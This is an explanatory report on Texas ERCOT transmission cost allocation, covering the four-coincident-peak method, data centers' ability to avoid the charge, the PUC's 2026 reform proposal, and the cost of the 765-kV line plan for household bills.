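Utilities that own high-voltage lines recover their costs from customers across the ERCOT grid. Bennett and Piracci put the total at $1.5 billion in 2010 and $5.1 billion in 2024. They expect it to exceed $12 billion a year by 2033 if Texas carries out its current plans, which would add at least $100 a year to the average household's bill.

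The state shares these costs by a method called "four coincident peaks", or 4CP. It works as follows:

1. ERCOT finds the 15-minute interval with the highest demand on the whole grid in each of June, July, August and September.
2. It averages each local utility's demand over those four intervals. That average sets the utility's share of transmission costs for the following year.
3. The local utility divides its share among classes of customers. Large industrial customers generally pay according to their own demand in the four intervals, while households usually pay for each kilowatt-hour they use at any time.

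A large customer can therefore avoid most of the charge by cutting its use for a total of one hour a year, if it guesses the right times. In the example below, transmission costs $5 billion a year and other customers average 79 GW in the four intervals. The data center uses 1 GW outside those intervals.

| Data center's choice | Its demand in the four intervals (GW) | It pays ($ million) | Everyone else pays ($ million) |
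|---|---|---|---|
| Runs normally | 1.0 | 62.5 | 4,937.5 |
| Cuts its use by 90% | 0.1 | 6.3 | 4,993.7 |
| Never connects | 0 | 0 | 5,000.0 |

The data center moves $56 million a year onto other customers by cutting its use. They still pay slightly less than if it had never connected, unless serving it requires new lines that cost more than $6 million a year.

A data center would have to cut its power use on many afternoons, because nobody knows in advance which interval will have the highest demand. The saving would pay for about 69 hours of cuts if idle chips cost $900 per megawatt-hour, as in the earlier example, or more than 220 hours if diesel generators replaced the power at $280 per megawatt-hour. Crypto miners give up less by stopping, so the method suits them even better.

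The argument for 4CP is that utilities build the network to carry peak demand, so customers who use less at the peak should pay less. Bennett and Piracci consider the method fair to most customers, who cannot cut much. They cite an estimate that only 20% to 30% of industrial customers respond to these price signals, usually with part of their load. ERCOT estimates avoided peak demand at 3.1 to 3.3 GW, which would shift about $200 million a year, or 4% of the total, at the rate in the example.

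### The PUC's review

SB 6 requires the PUC to amend its rules on sharing these costs by 31 December 2026. K&L Gates' *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, summarizes the staff's objections to 4CP. The four intervals are all in summer, so they miss winter shortages. High prices now tend to come in the evening, as solar output falls, so a customer who switches off at the afternoon peak may save money by doing so when the grid has power to spare. A large data center may need major upgrades to nearby lines even if it uses nothing during the four intervals.

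The staff also found a cost shift within local utilities, which divide transmission costs among customer classes using percentages that change only in a full rate case. If large customers grow quickly after one rate case, households keep paying their old share until the next.

Webb (2026) reported in *Texas regulators pitch grid cost revamp for data centers* that staff presented minimum payments for large users in May. The PUC published a full proposal on 9 July, which appears to be the latest step in the review. The table compares the proposal with the current method, using the PUC's *Proposal for Publication of Amendments* (2026).

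| | Current method | July 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks counted | One in each of four summer months | One in each of twelve months |
| Length of each interval | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Minimum charge for large loads | No statewide minimum | Based on at least the power they contracted for |
| Start of billing | Depends on measured use | When the capacity is available, even if the site is not running |
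| Duration of the minimum | – | At least 20 years |
| Customer class percentages | Updated in rate cases | Updated every year |

The minimum charge would stop new data centers from avoiding transmission costs, since their bills would no longer depend on what they used at the peak. Using the peaks from all twelve months would also shift some costs to customers with steady demand. If the twelve peaks in the example averaged 70 GW instead of 80, the 1 GW data center would pay about $71 million instead of $62.5 million. Homes, which use much of their power for summer air conditioning, would pay less.

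The July proposal's terms are tougher than those in the staff's March draft, which suggested a minimum charge for 10 to 15 years. But the March draft also recommended charging large loads for part of the upgrades to the wider network. The July proposal would make new large loads pay for their own connections in cash, with no discount. For the wider network, the PUC only asks whether the charge should also cover upgrades that a batch study recommends for a particular customer.

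Masum (2026), in *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?*, identifies this as the main question the proposal leaves open. Staff liked the principle of charging for upgrades but thought it would be hard to apply, because a new line serves other customers too.

Respondents to the PUC's review agreed on little about what should replace 4CP, according to *Now What?*, a note from another law firm, Lloyd Gosselink. REPAIR, a group of electricity retailers, argued in *Comments of Retail Electric Providers for Affordable, Innovative Rates* that reform could materially reduce household rates. It also wanted rates that would encourage customers to adopt technology for reducing demand, which may reflect what its members sell.

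### What the new lines will cost

The largest planned expense is a network of 765-kilovolt lines, a higher voltage than Texas has used before. ERCOT's *2024 RTP 345-kV Plan and Texas 765-kV Strategic Transmission Expansion Plan Comparison* (2025) puts the total construction cost at $32.99 billion. *An Economic Assessment of the 765-kV Strategic Transmission Expansion Plan* (Bennett, 2026) divides this into $17.2 billion for the 765-kilovolt lines, $4.7 billion for local upgrades in the Permian Basin and $11 billion for supporting work elsewhere.

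Customers will pay much more than the construction cost because utilities finance the lines over decades and earn a return on them. Bennett puts the lifetime cost at nearly $100 billion. The foundation estimates that the plan could add more than $3 billion a year to transmission charges. Construction could also run over budget. The last comparable program, which brought West Texas wind power to the cities, cost $6.9 billion instead of the planned $4.9 billion.

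The state has already committed to part of the plan. *PUC approves two statewide transmission lines* (Nogueras Ramos, 2026) reports that on 28 August the PUC unanimously approved more than 400 miles of lines running west from Bosque County, although senators and some House members had asked it to wait. The commission postponed a decision on a third line through South Texas. A separate $9.4 billion project in the eastern half of the state should enter service between 2030 and 2032, according to ERCOT's *Texas 765-kV-STEP Eastern Backbone Project* (2025).

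No official figure seems to exist for the data centers' share of this cost. In its *2024 Regional Transmission Plan (RTP) 345-kV Plan* (2025), ERCOT assumed a peak above 150 GW in 2030, about 50 GW of it from growth in large loads. That growth is about three quarters of the increase over the 2023 record. But large loads in this forecast also include hydrogen plants and oil fields switching to electric equipment, so data centers would account for less than three quarters of the cost if costs followed demand.

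ERCOT's slides also show about 24 GW of oil and gas demand in the Permian in 2030. This probably includes other customers in the region, because the industry study behind the plan forecast only 10.3 GW for oil and gas production. A University of Texas study had forecast 5.3 GW. Bennett reports that ERCOT now expects only about 3.1 GW of new oil and gas load by 2030, while its forecast for computing in the region has risen sharply. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *Permian Basin Reliability Plan* (2026) concludes that three of the lines, costing $9 billion, will almost exclusively serve data centers and export wind and solar power. That conclusion is overstated if the oil companies do electrify, but data centers have clearly become a much larger part of the case for the lines.

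Bennett argues that Texas could do without the 765-kilovolt lines by adding 4 to 5 GW of gas plants in West Texas and moving some generation elsewhere. Modeling for the foundation found almost the same energy prices with or without the lines. But the modeling assumed that peak demand would reach 148 GW in 2038 and that gas equipment would become easier to buy within a few years. The result is therefore weak evidence about a grid that has to serve 175 GW by 2032, with turbines already sold out for years.

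### Lines for customers who never arrive

If a data center never opens, the money spent on a shared line can't be recovered, and the remaining customers have to cover it. The project could fall through after the line is built, since utilities expect to finish many lines around the time the riskiest part of the forecast demand is due to arrive.

The PUC's March draft on connection standards had two financial deterrents besides the $50,000 per MW security. One was a non-refundable fee, also of $50,000 per MW. The other was that if a project withdrew or fell more than six months behind, the utility would deduct its costs from the security and return only 20% of the rest, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*.

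DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the PUC adopted softer rules on 18 September, dropping the fee and giving projects more time. Developers now pay a flat $100,000 for the first study, the minimum SB 6 allows. According to Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026), a utility must report a project's unused capacity to ERCOT once the project is 24 months behind schedule, and the utility then returns any security left after unpaid bills.

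The fee would have raised $3.25 billion from 65 GW of projects, about a tenth of the cost of the 765-kilovolt plan. Under the July proposal, utilities would have used that money and any forfeited security to reduce everyone's transmission charges. Two months before dropping the fee, the PUC and ERCOT told Abbott they were requiring data centers to help reduce residential bills (Lopez, 2026, *Texas utility agencies say they're taking action to protect ratepayers*).

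The remaining security for a 1 GW project is $50 million, less than one year of its transmission charge in the example above. The proposed 20-year minimum bill would protect other customers far better because it would be worth about $1.25 billion. But it would apply only to developers who sign an agreement, and a utility might recover little from a project company that goes bankrupt.

### Whether data centers raise or lower other bills

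Krishnamoorti told ABC13 Houston that a doubling of demand would require more grid capacity and that data centers could pay for only part of it. The opposing argument is that a transmission line costs about the same however much power it carries, so adding customers lowers the charge for each. Past growth gives this some support. Transmission costs more than tripled between 2010 and 2024, but the cost per megawatt-hour rose by a factor of only 2.2 because Texans used more power. However, utilities built some of those lines to serve that growth, so growth also added to the costs being shared.

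Who pays for transmission depends on how much demand the utilities can bill. The next table multiplies the example's rate of $62.5 million per GW by the 65 GW of Base Load, and compares the payments with the $3 billion a year that the 765-kilovolt plan would add.

| What happens to the 65 GW | Demand billed (GW) | Payments ($ billion a year) | Left after the plan's cost ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
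| All of it connects and pays for its full request | 65 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Half connects and pays in full | 32.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| All of it connects but avoids 90% of the charge | 6.5 | 0.4 | −2.6 |

Data centers would cover the plan's cost if utilities could bill them for about 48 GW. With a minimum charge, utilities could do that even if data centers used only half of the power they had contracted for. Without one, other customers' charges could rise even if all 65 GW connected.

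The table leaves out other transmission work. If data centers caused the whole $7 billion increase that Bennett and Piracci expect by 2033, utilities would have to bill them for 112 GW to cover it. Some of that increase comes from inflation and from lines for other customers, so the threshold probably lies between 48 and 112 GW.

The foundation estimates that a $7 billion increase costs each household about $100 a year. At that rate, the outcomes in the table range from a saving of about $16 a year to an extra $37. Wholesale prices could matter more, because even two hours a year at the $5,000 limit would add about $40 to the cost of supplying a home. A fairer transmission charge would not prevent those hours. Households would avoid that cost only if new supply arrived as fast as the data centers, or if the data centers cut their use before prices reached the limit.
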